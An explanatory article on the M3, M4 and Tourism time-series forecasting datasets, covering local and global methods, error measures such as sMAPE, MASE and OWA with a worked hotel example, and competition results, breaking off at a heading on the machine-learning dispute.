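# The M3, M4 and Tourism datasets as benchmarks for whether forecasting methods transfer between datasets

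## Forecasting methods, transfer and the measurement of error

M3, M4 and Tourism are public collections of time series from forecasting competitions whose results appeared in 2000, 2018 and 2011 respectively. A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular times, such as the hotel nights a region sells each month. The organisers held back the last part of every series, and entrants forecast it from the earlier part. Anyone can still download the data and score a new method in the same way.

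Researchers also use these datasets to test whether a method that forecasts well on one dataset, or a model trained on it, also forecasts well on another. This matters to firms with only a few short series, which cannot train a large model of their own and would like to use one trained on other data. So far, the evidence for transfer is fairly strong between similar economic datasets and weaker when the new data come from a different domain.

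### Series, history and horizon

Each series in these collections is univariate, meaning it has one number per time step and no outside information such as prices or weather. The task is to use the observed values $y_1, \dots, y_T$, called the history, to predict the next $H$ values, $y_{T+1}, \dots, y_{T+H}$, where $H$ is called the horizon.

A hypothetical region sells 80, 120, 160 and 90 thousand hotel nights in the four quarters of one year, and 90, 125, 170 and 95 thousand in the next. This history has eight values, and a quarterly forecast for the following year has a horizon of four quarters.

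In *Time Series Patterns*, Sankaran (2021) defines a trend as a long-run rise or fall. A seasonal pattern recurs over a fixed and known period. The hotel series has both, because each quarter is higher than the same quarter a year earlier and the third quarter is always the year's peak. Its seasonal period, written $m$, is 4; for monthly data with a yearly pattern, $m$ is 12. Many economic series also rise and fall in cycles of no fixed length, which are much harder to use in forecasting.

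### Local methods

A local method treats every series as a separate problem. The simplest is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observation, so for the hotels it gives 95 for all four coming quarters. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last value from the same season, which gives 90, 125, 170 and 95. Both methods are crude, but they are surprisingly useful baselines that any serious method should beat.

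Exponential smoothing forecasts with a weighted average of past values, in which the weights shrink as the values get older. In its basic form it keeps a running estimate of the level of the series, $\ell_t$, and updates it after each observation:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

Simple exponential smoothing uses the latest estimate of a series' level as its forecast, then adjusts that level by a fraction $\alpha$ of the forecast error. In an example from the teaching page *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, $\alpha$ is 0.3, the forecast is 128 and the actual value is 133, so the next forecast rises by 0.3 × 5, to 129.5. At $\alpha = 1$ the method becomes the naive forecast, and at $\alpha = 0$ the level never changes. Larger versions add a slope and a seasonal pattern. The family is called ETS, for error, trend and seasonal. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for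 exponential smoothing* describes how these parts can be combined in additive or multiplicative form.

ARIMA starts from the correlations between a series and its own past. It first takes differences between consecutive observations, to remove a trend, and if necessary differences between the same season in successive years. It then forecasts the differenced series, $y'_t$, from its recent values and from recent forecast errors, $\varepsilon$:

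$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q} + \varepsilon_t$$

Software can choose how many terms to include. According to OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a model with one difference and no other terms is a random walk, and its best forecast is again the last observation.

Theta, which Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos published in 2000, won M3. The standard version removes any seasonality and then creates two new series. The first is the straight line that best fits the deseasonalised data, and the second doubles every deviation from that line. Theta extends the line, forecasts the second series by simple exponential smoothing, averages the two forecasts and puts the seasonality back. This amounts to simple exponential smoothing with a drift equal to half the slope of the fitted line.

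### Global methods

A global method fits one forecasting function to many series together. Most of the global models in transfer studies are neural networks. Training cuts the histories into many windows, each with a stretch of input and the values that followed it, and adjusts the network's parameters to make its forecasts of those values as accurate as possible on average. Two common networks are N-BEATS, which builds its forecast in successive blocks, and DeepAR, which outputs a probability distribution.

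Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, prove that a single function can reproduce the forecasts a local algorithm makes for any finite set of series, even one that includes both car sales and interest rates. The local algorithm gives the same forecast to any two series with identical histories, so each distinct history has only one forecast, and a single function can map every history to its forecast. The result requires the function to take in the whole history. If two series share their last twelve values but differ earlier, their local forecasts may differ, but a global model that uses only the last twelve values must give both the same forecast.

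That is an existence result, and it gives no guarantee that training will find the right function. The case for pooling rests on a second argument, about overfitting. For errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on the training data, $E_{\text{out}}$ the expected error on unseen data, $N$ the number of independent examples and $|\mathcal{H}|$ the number of functions the algorithm can choose from. A local algorithm chooses a separate function for each of $K$ series, so there are $|\mathcal{H}|^K$ possible combinations and $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ becomes $K\log|\mathcal{H}|$. A global algorithm chooses one function for all the series. Adding series increases $N$, which shrinks the penalty for the global algorithm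 but not for the local one, because $K$ grows too. A global model can therefore be much more complex than any of the local models it replaces without a larger penalty.

The bound assumes that the training examples and the unseen ones come from the same source. It is a reason to expect good forecasts for more series of the same kind, but it does not apply to series from another collection.

### What carries over to new data

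ETS estimates its smoothing parameters separately for each series, so a forecaster who applies it to Tourism after M3 doesn't reuse any of the values estimated on M3. The forecaster reuses only the rules for which versions of ETS to consider, how to choose among them and how to fit them. ETS transfers to Tourism if those rules also suit the Tourism series.

When a network trained on M4 forecasts a series from another dataset, its parameters stay fixed and the new series' history enters only as input. If the new data contain a seasonal period or a kind of growth that M4 lacks, the parameters may not fit it. A network can also fail catastrophically on series whose values are much larger or smaller than those in its training data, even if only the units differ. To prevent this, Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting*,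 divide each input window by its largest value and multiply the forecast by that value afterwards.

Oreshkin and colleagues point out that the fixed rules of ETS and ARIMA come from analysts, who drew on their experience of what works for which sort of series. A network learns its rules from a collection of series. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because both take general knowledge about forecasting from earlier data, though for the network it is at least possible to list those data.

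Oreshkin and colleagues also set out conditions for zero-shot forecasting, in which a model forecasts series from a collection it was not trained on:

- The source collection (for training) and the target collection (for testing) must be distinct, and no series in one may be a rescaled or shifted copy of a series in the other.
- The model sees the target series one at a time, so that it cannot learn from the target collection as a whole.
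- Any adjustment of the model may use only the history of the series it is about to forecast.

Under these conditions the network has the same input as a local method, the history of one series, so the natural comparison is with Theta or ETS. Fine-tuning, where the researcher continues to train the model on the target collection, is an easier test.

### Three meanings of transfer

People use the word for tests of very different difficulty.

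The bound above covers transfer to new series from the same collection, as when a model trains on some of M4's monthly series and forecasts others. The organisers drew M4's series at random from one large database, so the series the model forecasts resemble those it trained on.

In transfer to a similar collection, a model trains on M4 and forecasts M3. The series are different, but both collections consist largely of business, financial and economic data at similar sampling intervals. Tourism differs more from M4 because its subject is narrower, but it also has monthly, quarterly and yearly series, with the usual twelve-month or four-quarter seasons.

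In transfer to a different domain, a model trains on economic data, for example, and forecasts the hourly electricity use of 370 customers or the hourly traffic on 963 freeway lanes, two other targets in the study by Oreshkin and colleagues. The sampling interval and the seasonal period can change along with the subject. One of the study's source collections, economic data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, had no hourly series. The researchers used what they knew about the target data to adapt the monthly series, interpolating a point between each pair of neighbours so that a season of 12 steps became one of 24, the number of hours in a day.

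Success in one of these tests is weak evidence that a model will succeed in another. A model that is trained on M4 and forecasts M3 accurately may have learned patterns found mainly in economic series.

### Measures of error

An error of 5 is large for an interest rate and trivial for a count of hotel nights, so a score that averages over many series has to remove the units. Percentage errors do it by dividing by the size of the values. Write $\hat{y}$ for a forecast and $e_i = |y_{T+i}-\hat{y}_{T+i}|$ for the absolute error $i$ steps ahead. The mean absolute percentage error is

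$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{100\,e_i}{|y_{T+i}|}$$

and the symmetric version is

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{200\,e_i}{|y_{T+i}|+|\hat{y}_{T+i}|}$$

MAPE becomes very large when an actual value is close to zero. sMAPE cannot exceed 200, but it is not symmetric. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40 and a forecast of 50 scores 66.7.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, advised against every measure that M3 had used, on the ground that they can be infinite, undefined or misleading on ordinary data. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error instead. In its seasonal form it is

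$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}|y_{T+i}-\hat{y}_{T+i}|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{j=m+1}^{T}|y_j-y_{j-m}|}$$

The denominator is the average absolute error that the seasonal naive forecast would have made within the history. For data without seasons, $m = 1$ and the denominator uses the plain naive forecast one step ahead. For such data, a MASE of 2 means errors about twice as large as those one-step errors. Since forecasts several steps ahead are harder, a value above 1 at a long horizon does not necessarily mean the forecast is poor. MASE is undefined only when the history is constant or repeats exactly from one seasonal cycle to the next. Competitions and papers have used slightly different versions of sMAPE and MASE.

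M4 ranked its point forecasts by the overall weighted average, or OWA, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right]$$

Naive2 is the naive forecast adjusted for seasonality. Its OWA is 1 by definition, and a lower OWA is better. The sMAPE and MASE in the formula are averages over all the series, so OWA measures a method's performance on a whole collection.

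### A worked example

Suppose the hotels go on to sell 96, 132, 180 and 100 thousand nights, and some method had forecast 100, 130, 174 and 104.

| Quarter | Actual | Forecast | Absolute error | Actual + forecast | Error ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 100 | 4 | 196 | 0.0204 |
| 2 | 132 | 130 | 2 | 262 | 0.0076 |
| 3 | 180 | 174 | 6 | 354 | 0.0169 |
| 4 | 100 | 104 | 4 | 204 | 0.0196 |

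The last column adds up to 0.0646. Multiplied by 200/4, that gives an sMAPE of 3.23%.

For MASE, the numerator is the average absolute error, (4 + 2 + 6 + 4)/4 = 4. The denominator is the average absolute difference between the first and second years of the history, (10 + 5 + 10 + 5)/4 = 7.5. MASE is therefore 4/7.5 = 0.53.

The seasonal naive forecast of 90, 125, 170 and 95 misses by 6, 7, 10 and 5, giving an sMAPE of 5.69% and a MASE of 0.93. The plain naive forecast of 95 for every quarter does far worse, with an sMAPE of 25.15% and a MASE of 4.27. Nearly all of its error comes from the second and third quarters, when sales are far above 95. Results from one series prove very little. Published scores are averages over hundreds or thousands of series, and a small difference in the average can hide large gains on some series and losses on others.

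All these measures judge a single number per step. Some models output a whole distribution, and for them researchers use the continuous ranked probability score. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the actual value $y$ is at most $z$, and 0 otherwise. The scaled version, sCRPS, removes the units by dividing the total over all series and steps by the total size of the actual values:

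$$\text{sCRPS} = \frac{\sum_{s,i}\text{CRPS}(F_{s,T+i},\,y_{s,T+i})}{\sum_{s,i}|y_{s,T+i}|}$$

Here $s$ indexes the series. In the first quarter above, the actual value was 96. A forecast that puts all its probability on 100 has a CRPS of 4, the same as its absolute error. One that puts half on 92 and half on 100 has a CRPS of 2, because it puts probability on both sides of the outcome. If the method gives only its four point forecasts, its sCRPS for the year is 16/508, or about 0.031.

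## What the M3, M4 and Tourism collections contain

The strength of the evidence from a transfer test between M3, M4 and Tourism depends on how similar their series are. Papers sometimes report different series lengths or forecast horizons for the same collection, so these details also matter when comparing published scores.

### Where the series come from

Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon assembled M3's 3,003 series. M3 was the third in a line of competitions that began in 1982 with 1,001 series, and it was meant to repeat and extend the earlier ones with more data and more methods. Makridakis and Hibon chose the series by quota to cover several subjects and sampling intervals. They required a history of at least 14 values for a yearly series, 16 for a quarterly one, 48 for a monthly one and 60 for the rest.

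M4 had a similar purpose. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) lists three ways in which M4 went beyond its predecessors: many more series, more forecasting methods, and a test of prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The organisers drew the 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000 on 28 December 2017, four days before the competition opened. They withheld the starting dates until the competition ended so that entrants could not easily identify a series and look up what happened next.

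M4 is a fair sample of that database because its series were selected at random, but the database itself contains only a selection of time series. Most of the M4 series concern economics, finance, demography and industry. A smaller number cover trade, wages, real estate, transport, natural resources, the environment and tourism. Training on M4 therefore probably exposes a model to some tourism data before it is tested on the Tourism collection.

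*The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) used 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series, 1,311 in total. The series came from tourism bodies, including Tourism Australia, the Hong Kong Tourism Board and Tourism New Zealand, and from academics who had published earlier forecasting studies. The working paper of the same title (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2008) gives slightly larger counts of 380 monthly and 530 yearly series, which still appear in library catalogues.

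The public version of Tourism contains only part of the data used in the original study. Athanasopoulos and colleagues also tested models with explanatory variables, outside information that might help predict tourism demand. *Analysis with the 2010 tourism forecasting competition data* (Ellis, 2016) notes that these variables are not available, so researchers using the public data can test only univariate methods. It introduces Tcomp, an R package that makes the series easy to load. *Tourism forecasting competition data in the Tcomp R package*, a blog post about the package, applies a single comparison function to both Tourism and M3 series, since they come in the same format.

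The series in the package have codes for names. Y5, for example, is a yearly series that rises from 27,186 in 1973 to 234,763 in 2007, with the last four years held back as the test set. Its description field reads "No description available", so a forecaster can't tell from the data what the series measures.

### Size, length and horizon

Researchers usually divide each collection into frequency groups, such as M4's monthly series, because the forecast horizon and seasonal period depend on the sampling interval. The table uses figures that Oreshkin and colleagues compiled for all three collections. Lengths are in observations and include the test part.

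| Frequency group | Series | Horizon | Shortest | Longest | Average length | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 yearly | 645 | 6 | 20 | 47 | 28 | 10% |
| M3 quarterly | 756 | 8 | 24 | 72 | 49 | 1% |
| M3 monthly | 1,428 | 18 | 66 | 144 | 117 | 2% |
| M3 other | 174 | 8 | 71 | 104 | 77 | 0% |
| M4 yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 19 | 841 | 37 | 18% |
| M4 quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 24 | 874 | 100 | 11% |
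| M4 monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 60 | 2,812 | 234 | 6% |
| M4 weekly | 359 | 13 | 93 | 2,610 | 1,035 | 16% |
| M4 daily | 4,227 | 14 | 107 | 9,933 | 2,371 | 2% |
| M4 hourly | 414 | 48 | 748 | 1,008 | 902 | 17% |
| Tourism yearly | 518 | 4 | 11 | 47 | 24 | 23% |
| Tourism quarterly | 427 | 8 | 30 | 130 | 100 | 39% |
| Tourism monthly | 366 | 24 | 91 | 333 | 298 | 51% |

Some papers give other lengths for M3. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (Olivares, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) gives 14 to 126 observations in its description of M3 and 20 to 144 in its table. Both ranges are correct, because the first counts only the history and the second also counts the test part. The shortest yearly series has 14 values of history and 6 test values, and the longest monthly series has 126 and 18. M4's organisers likewise required at least 13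 values of history for a yearly series and 42 for a monthly one, and adding the horizons gives the 19 and 60 in the table.

The difference matters most for short series. The shortest yearly series in Tourism has 11 values, which leaves seven for a method to use after the organisers' four test years are removed. The yearly group is also small as a whole, with 12,757 observations in 518 series in *tourism_yearly (TsFile format)*, a converted copy. That is very little data for training a neural network, so a model trained on other data could be especially useful here.

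The original Tourism competition used forecast horizons of 24 months for monthly series and 4 years for yearly series, whereas M3 and M4 use 18 months and 6 years. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 months and 6 years for Tourism as well. Errors generally grow with the horizon, so its Tourism scores are not comparable with those from the original competition, even though the series are the same.

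M4 is much larger than the other two collections, and the gap is wider in observations than in number of series. Multiplying the number of series in each group by their average length gives roughly 25 million observations for M4, 236,000 for M3 and 164,000 for Tourism. Daily series make up only 4% of M4's series but contain about 40% of its observations. If a researcher pooled all of M4 and drew training windows in proportion to the observations, about two in five would come from daily data. Olivares and colleagues warn that when a model trains on several frequencies at once, the abundant high-frequency data can dominate what it learns. Oreshkin and colleagues avoid this problem by training a separate network for each frequency group and sampling the series within each group evenly.

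M4 also has some odd records. Its longest yearly series has 841 values, which would span more than eight centuries if the "yearly" label is correct. Such series are rare, and the average yearly series has 37 values.

### What "erratic" means

The last column of the table uses a classification that Syntetos, Boylan and Croston devised for demand data. It depends partly on how often a series is zero and partly on the squared coefficient of variation,

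$$\text{CV}^2 = \left(\frac{s}{\bar{y}}\right)^2$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the series and $s$ its standard deviation. A series with few or no zeros is smooth if this number is low and erratic if it is high. The usual cutoff is 0.49, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 70% of the mean. A series with many zeros is intermittent, or lumpy if its non-zero values also vary a lot.

A series classed as "erratic" isn't necessarily hard to predict, because the formula ignores the order of the values. The hotel series used earlier to explain the error measures has a clear summer peak, but its squared coefficient of variation is below 0.1, so it counts as smooth. A beach resort that sold exactly 10, 40, 150 and 20 thousand nights in the four quarters of every year would have a squared coefficient of about 1, well into the erratic range, but the seasonal naive forecast would predict its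 sales without any error. Strong growth can also make a predictable series count as erratic, because early values lie far below the mean and late ones far above it.

The collections differ greatly in their share of erratic series. Among monthly series, 51% are erratic in Tourism, compared with 2% in M3 and 6% in M4. Weighting each group by its number of series gives overall shares of about 36% for Tourism, 3% for M3 and 10% for M4.

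In M3 and M4, yearly series are also more often erratic than quarterly or monthly ones, whereas in Tourism the erratic share rises from 23% of yearly series to 39% of quarterly and 51% of monthly ones. Seasonal swings probably explain much of the variation in Tourism, because yearly totals hide the difference between high and low season that monthly series record. The comparison is imperfect, since the yearly and monthly groups are not simply the same series at two levels of detail.

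Erratic series make up 36% of Tourism. Oreshkin and colleagues report that every value in the collection is positive, as in M3 and M4, so none of its series can be intermittent. Olivares and colleagues mistakenly describe the 36% as "erratic or intermittent", and Wolff and colleagues repeat this. Olivares and colleagues also give the share of erratic series in M4 as 18%, but that is the figure for its yearly group and is nearly twice the share for the whole collection.

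The naive forecast was very hard to beat on Tourism's yearly series. Tourism's irregular data has been blamed for this, but that explanation doesn't fit well, because the yearly group is the least erratic of the three. A simpler explanation is that yearly data have no seasonal pattern for a better method to exploit, and many of the histories are very short.

### Do they represent real forecasting work?

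M3, M4 and Tourism contain real data, which makes them better evidence than simulated series. Writing as a practitioner in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, Brundage (2019) calls M4 a huge success for comparing 60 methods on 100,000 real-world series, but also sees differences between the competition and the forecasting problems practitioners face.

No series in the M3, M4 or Tourism collections contains a zero, but a shop that forecasts sales of individual products has to deal with days on which it sells nothing. The shop would also know its prices and planned promotions. M5, the competition that followed M4, was closer to this situation. It used around 42,000 related daily sales series from Walmart, from single products up to totals for large areas, together with prices, promotions and the day of the week. Good results on M4 don't show that a method can use any of this information.

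High-frequency data are scarce as well. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of M4, all of Tourism, and all of M3 except the 174 series in its "other" group. M4 has only 414 hourly series, less than 0.5% of the collection, and the organisers classified all of them as "other" instead of assigning them an economic subject. An average over all of M4 is therefore almost no evidence about hourly forecasting. The separate hourly results are more useful for electricity demand or traffic, but they come from a small sample.

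The forecast horizons are a strength of these collections. Olivares and colleagues argue that the organisers of the M competitions chose them to match how far ahead people in different fields plan. They criticise the recent practice of extending those horizons to 10 or 15 times their original length, which they associate with the GIFT-Eval benchmark for general forecasting models. They say this makes the test an academic exercise. Their argument is reasonable for the monthly data, because the original 18-month horizon covers a budget year with some margin, and a horizon ten times as long would mean forecasting 15 years ahead.

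These collections reasonably represent routine forecasting of business and economic totals, one series at a time. They are much less informative about product-level demand or any problem where outside information matters.

### How alike the three collections are

The series in M3 and M4 fall under the same six subjects. "Micro" covers microeconomic data, such as figures for individual firms, and "macro" covers data on whole economies.

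| Subject | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 27.6% | 25.1% |
| Macro | 24.3% | 19.4% |
| Industry | 17.3% | 18.8% |
| Demographic | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| Finance | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| Other | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The main difference is finance, whose share is more than twice as large in M4. Giving M3 the same mix as M4 would mean replacing about 16% of its series with series on other subjects. But for a network that trains on one frequency group at a time, the relevant mix is the one within each group, where the match is worse. The same calculation gives 17% for monthly series, 24% for quarterly and 33% for yearly. Demographic series are 38% of M3's yearly group and only 5% of M4's, while macroeconomic series are 44% of M3's quarterly group and 22% of M4's. These subject labels are too broad to establish how similar the series look. For example, a population count and a firm's sales may both grow smoothly,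 and two financial series may have nothing in common.

In other respects M3 and M4 are similar. Their forecast horizons are identical for yearly, quarterly and monthly data, and most series in both are smooth. But M4's quarterly and monthly series are on average twice as long as M3's, and a larger share of M4's series is erratic in each group they share. The two datasets do not seem to overlap. Oreshkin and colleagues searched for exact matches and found none between M4 and M3, or between M4 and Tourism.

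Tourism has a single subject, and its series vary more. Comparing a method that models the seasons with one that ignores them can show whether seasonality is the reason. Wolff and colleagues report the root mean squared error of ETS as a fraction of that of the plain naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. Where ETS does far better, the series must contain a strong pattern that the naive forecast misses.

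| ETS error ÷ naive error | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| M4 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Tourism | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Tourism looks like M4 on yearly data, which have no seasons, but the two differ on quarterly data. On monthly data, ETS cuts the naive error by more than half in Tourism, but by only 12% in M4 and 16% in M3. ARIMA shows the same monthly pattern, with ratios to the naive error of 0.50 for Tourism, 0.89 for M4 and 0.85 for M3. The most likely explanation is that Tourism's seasonal patterns are much stronger, since stronger trends should also produce a difference in the yearly data.

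Wolff and colleagues average the errors in their original units before dividing, so series with large values count for more. They also hold back the last three horizons of each series. For yearly data that is 18 values, more than the shortest Tourism series has, so the yearly figure deserves less weight than the others. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the wide gap in the monthly column.

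Much of the variation that makes Tourism erratic is therefore probably regular, and a method that handles seasons well can use it. M4's monthly series also have 12-month seasons, but with much smaller swings. For a network trained on those series, forecasting Tourism is a harder test of transfer than forecasting M3, where the seasonal patterns are about as weak as in M4.

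## What the original competitions showed, and why their data became standard

The M3, Tourism and M4 competitions provide early evidence on whether methods transfer between datasets, because all three tested Theta, ARIMA and some form of exponential smoothing. A local method fits each series separately, so only its rules carry over from one collection to the next. If those rules suit economic series in general, the method should rank about equally well in each competition.

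### M3 (2000)

Forecasting competitions were controversial when they began, as Hyndman, in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, recalls. Many statisticians did not believe that simple methods could match sophisticated ones. After the first M competition, in 1982, its organisers concluded that:

- complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones;
- the ranking of methods depends on the error measure;
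- a combination of methods is on average more accurate than the methods in it;
- the accuracy of each method depends on the horizon.

*The M3-competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) compared 24 methods, including several commercial packages. Its conclusions were similar to those of the earlier competitions, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page.

Theta won M3 with an average sMAPE of 13.01%. ForecastPro, a commercial program that picks a model for each series from exponential smoothing, ARIMA and moving averages, came second with 13.19%. A plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing scored 13.52%, an automatic ARIMA 14.01% and Naive2 15.47%. Theta is a simple method, so its win supported the claim that complex methods don't necessarily forecast more accurately than simple ones.

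The order of the top methods depended on the error measure. In *R vs Autobox vs ForecastPro vs …*, on R-bloggers, Rob Hyndman recalculated the errors from the published forecasts. Theta still had lower sMAPE and MASE than ForecastPro and ForecastX, another commercial program, but ForecastX had a slightly lower MAPE than Theta (17.35% against 17.42%).

### Tourism (2011)

Athanasopoulos and colleagues found that pure time series methods were more accurate than econometric models with explanatory variables. For monthly and quarterly data, three fully automatic algorithms gave accurate point forecasts, and two of them also produced prediction intervals that contained the outcome about as often as they should. On yearly data, few methods beat the naive forecast.

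A contest on the website Kaggle then opened the same data to the public, with one part for yearly series and another for monthly and quarterly series. A team called SaliMali won the monthly and quarterly part with a weighted combination of statistical methods. LeeCBaker, who entered both parts, combined the naive forecast with a linear trend and a weighted regression.

The organisers published errors for each frequency group but no overall average. In *N-BEATS*, Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019) calculated one from the published figures. ForecastPro has an average MAPE of 19.84%, Theta and ETS both have 20.88%, ARIMA has 20.96% and the seasonal naive forecast has 21.25%. LeeCBaker's entry did better than all of them, at 19.35%.

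This average counts every forecast step equally, so the monthly group, which has the longest horizon, makes up 62% of the average but only 28% of the series. If every series counts equally instead, Theta comes first of the organisers' methods at 20.7%, the seasonal naive forecast second at 21.0% and ForecastPro third at 21.1%. Whether Theta beats ForecastPro on Tourism therefore depends on the weighting.

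### M4 (2018)

M4 ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018, and the University of Nicosia lists €27,000 in prize money. Of 248 participants, 50 submitted point forecasts and prediction intervals for all 100,000 series, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory*. Other accounts give 49 submissions. The organisers also ran about a dozen benchmark methods, which is why many papers refer to 60 or 61 methods.

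| Entry | Type | Average sMAPE | OWA | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | Exponential smoothing with a neural network | 11.37% | 0.821 | 1 |
| Montero-Manso and others | Learned combination of mostly statistical methods | 11.72% | 0.838 | 2 |
| ProLogistica | Weighted combination of statistical methods | 11.85% | 0.841 | 3 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri | Best single statistical method | 11.99% | 0.861 | 8 |
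| Trotta | Best pure machine learning method | 12.89% | 0.915 | 23 |

Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won M4 with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. The exponential smoothing tracks the level and seasonal pattern of each series separately, while the neural network learns from many series at once. The second-place team trained a model to set the weights for combining several standard methods on each series.

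The hybrid's sMAPE was nearly 10% lower than that of M4's benchmark, an average of three exponential smoothing methods, whereas Theta had beaten the same benchmark by only 4% in M3. This weakened the old conclusion about complexity, because a complicated method won M4 by a larger margin than a simple one had won M3. But Smyl designed different network architectures by hand for different parts of M4, so the win is little evidence that the hybrid would work as well on another collection.

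### Which rankings held

M3 and Tourism allow the most direct comparison of local methods. The table uses figures that Oreshkin and colleagues compiled. The M3 columns give sMAPE and the Tourism columns give MAPE, so values should be compared only within a column. The naive baseline is Naive2 for M3 and the seasonal naive forecast for Tourism.

| | M3 yearly | Tourism yearly | M3 quarterly | Tourism quarterly | M3 monthly | Tourism monthly |
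|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 16.90 | 23.45 | 8.96 | 16.15 | 13.85 | 22.11 |
| ForecastPro | 17.14 | 26.36 | 9.77 | 15.72 | 13.86 | 19.91 |
| ARIMA | 17.73 | 28.03 | 10.26 | 16.23 | 14.81 | 21.13 |
| Naive baseline | 17.88 | 23.61 | 9.95 | 16.46 | 16.91 | 22.56 |

In all six columns, Theta beats the naive baseline and ForecastPro beats ARIMA. The M3 entry labelled ARIMA was ForecastPro restricted to ARIMA models, so the gap in M3 shows the benefit of letting the program choose from several model families. The ARIMA benchmark on Tourism was a different program, so ForecastPro's lead there may have other causes.

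Theta leads in every M3 column but only in the yearly column for Tourism. On monthly Tourism data, its error is more than two points above ForecastPro's and close to that of the seasonal naive forecast. One likely reason is that standard Theta removes a single fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history. The average monthly series covers about 23 years in Tourism, long enough for holiday seasons to change, compared with about eight years in M3.

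For yearly series, Theta, ForecastPro and ARIMA all beat the naive forecast on M3, by 1% to 5%. On Tourism, only Theta beats it, and only slightly. ForecastPro's error is 12% higher than the naive forecast's, and ARIMA's is 19% higher.

Some of this may come from the switch from sMAPE to MAPE, which penalizes large overestimates more heavily. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 200 has an error of 100% under MAPE but 67% under sMAPE. A method that extends a trend too far would therefore look worse on Tourism than on M3. The measure also matters for ETS, whose yearly MAPE on Tourism is 17% higher than the naive forecast's. In the comparison by Wolff and colleagues, its root mean squared error was 11% lower than the naive forecast's, though that comparison also used a longer test period.

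Close rankings can also change when someone repeats the test. In the original results, ETS had a lower error than Theta on quarterly Tourism data (16.05% against 16.15%), but a rerun in freerangestats.info's *Tourism competition data* (2016) put Theta first for horizons of four quarters or more.

The M4 organisers ran Theta, ETS and ARIMA as benchmarks, and all three had an OWA of about 0.90. This was clearly better than Naive2, which has an OWA of 1, and slightly better than the best pure machine learning entry, but well behind the winners.

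The competitions suggest that established local methods usually beat naive forecasts on new economic data, except on short yearly series, but researchers can't rely on how those methods rank against each other. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) propose that future organisers hold a forecasting "athlon", a set of contests with different characteristics, to make it easier to see which methods do well across them.

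### Are the differences larger than chance?

M3's organisers based their conclusions on descriptive statistics. In *The M3 competition*, Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) note a complaint in one commentary that nobody had tested the results for significance, and they run such tests themselves.

Koning and colleagues found that some methods are significantly more accurate than others. They also confirmed that a method's complexity is unrelated to its accuracy. But they found that the M3 conclusion that a combination is better than the methods in it had not been proved.

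Even when there is a significant difference somewhere among 24 methods, the gap between two particular methods may not be meaningful. On M3's monthly series, Theta scored 13.85% and ForecastPro 13.86%, a difference too small to justify choosing one over the other.

For M4, the editors of the journal issue on the competition reported a test called multiple comparisons with the best. The analyst ranks all methods on each series, averages each method's ranks, and checks whether each average differs from the best by more than chance would explain. Makridakis and colleagues list Smyl's hybrid, the learned combination and the ProLogistica entry among the methods that this test could not distinguish.

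With 100,000 series, even small differences in average rank should be detectable. The winner's lead in average error therefore probably came much more from larger gains on some series than from beating its closest rivals more often. A firm that forecasts a few series might see no benefit from using the winner instead of the third-placed method.

M4 gave combinations stronger support than M3 had. Twelve of its 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches. Fotios Petropoulos, one of the editors, took the median of the forecasts from the top six submissions. This median had a significantly better average rank than any single entry, though it was only level with the top six on the competition's own accuracy measures. He chose those six after the results were known, so this is weaker evidence than a combination entered in advance would be.

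### The dispute over machine learning

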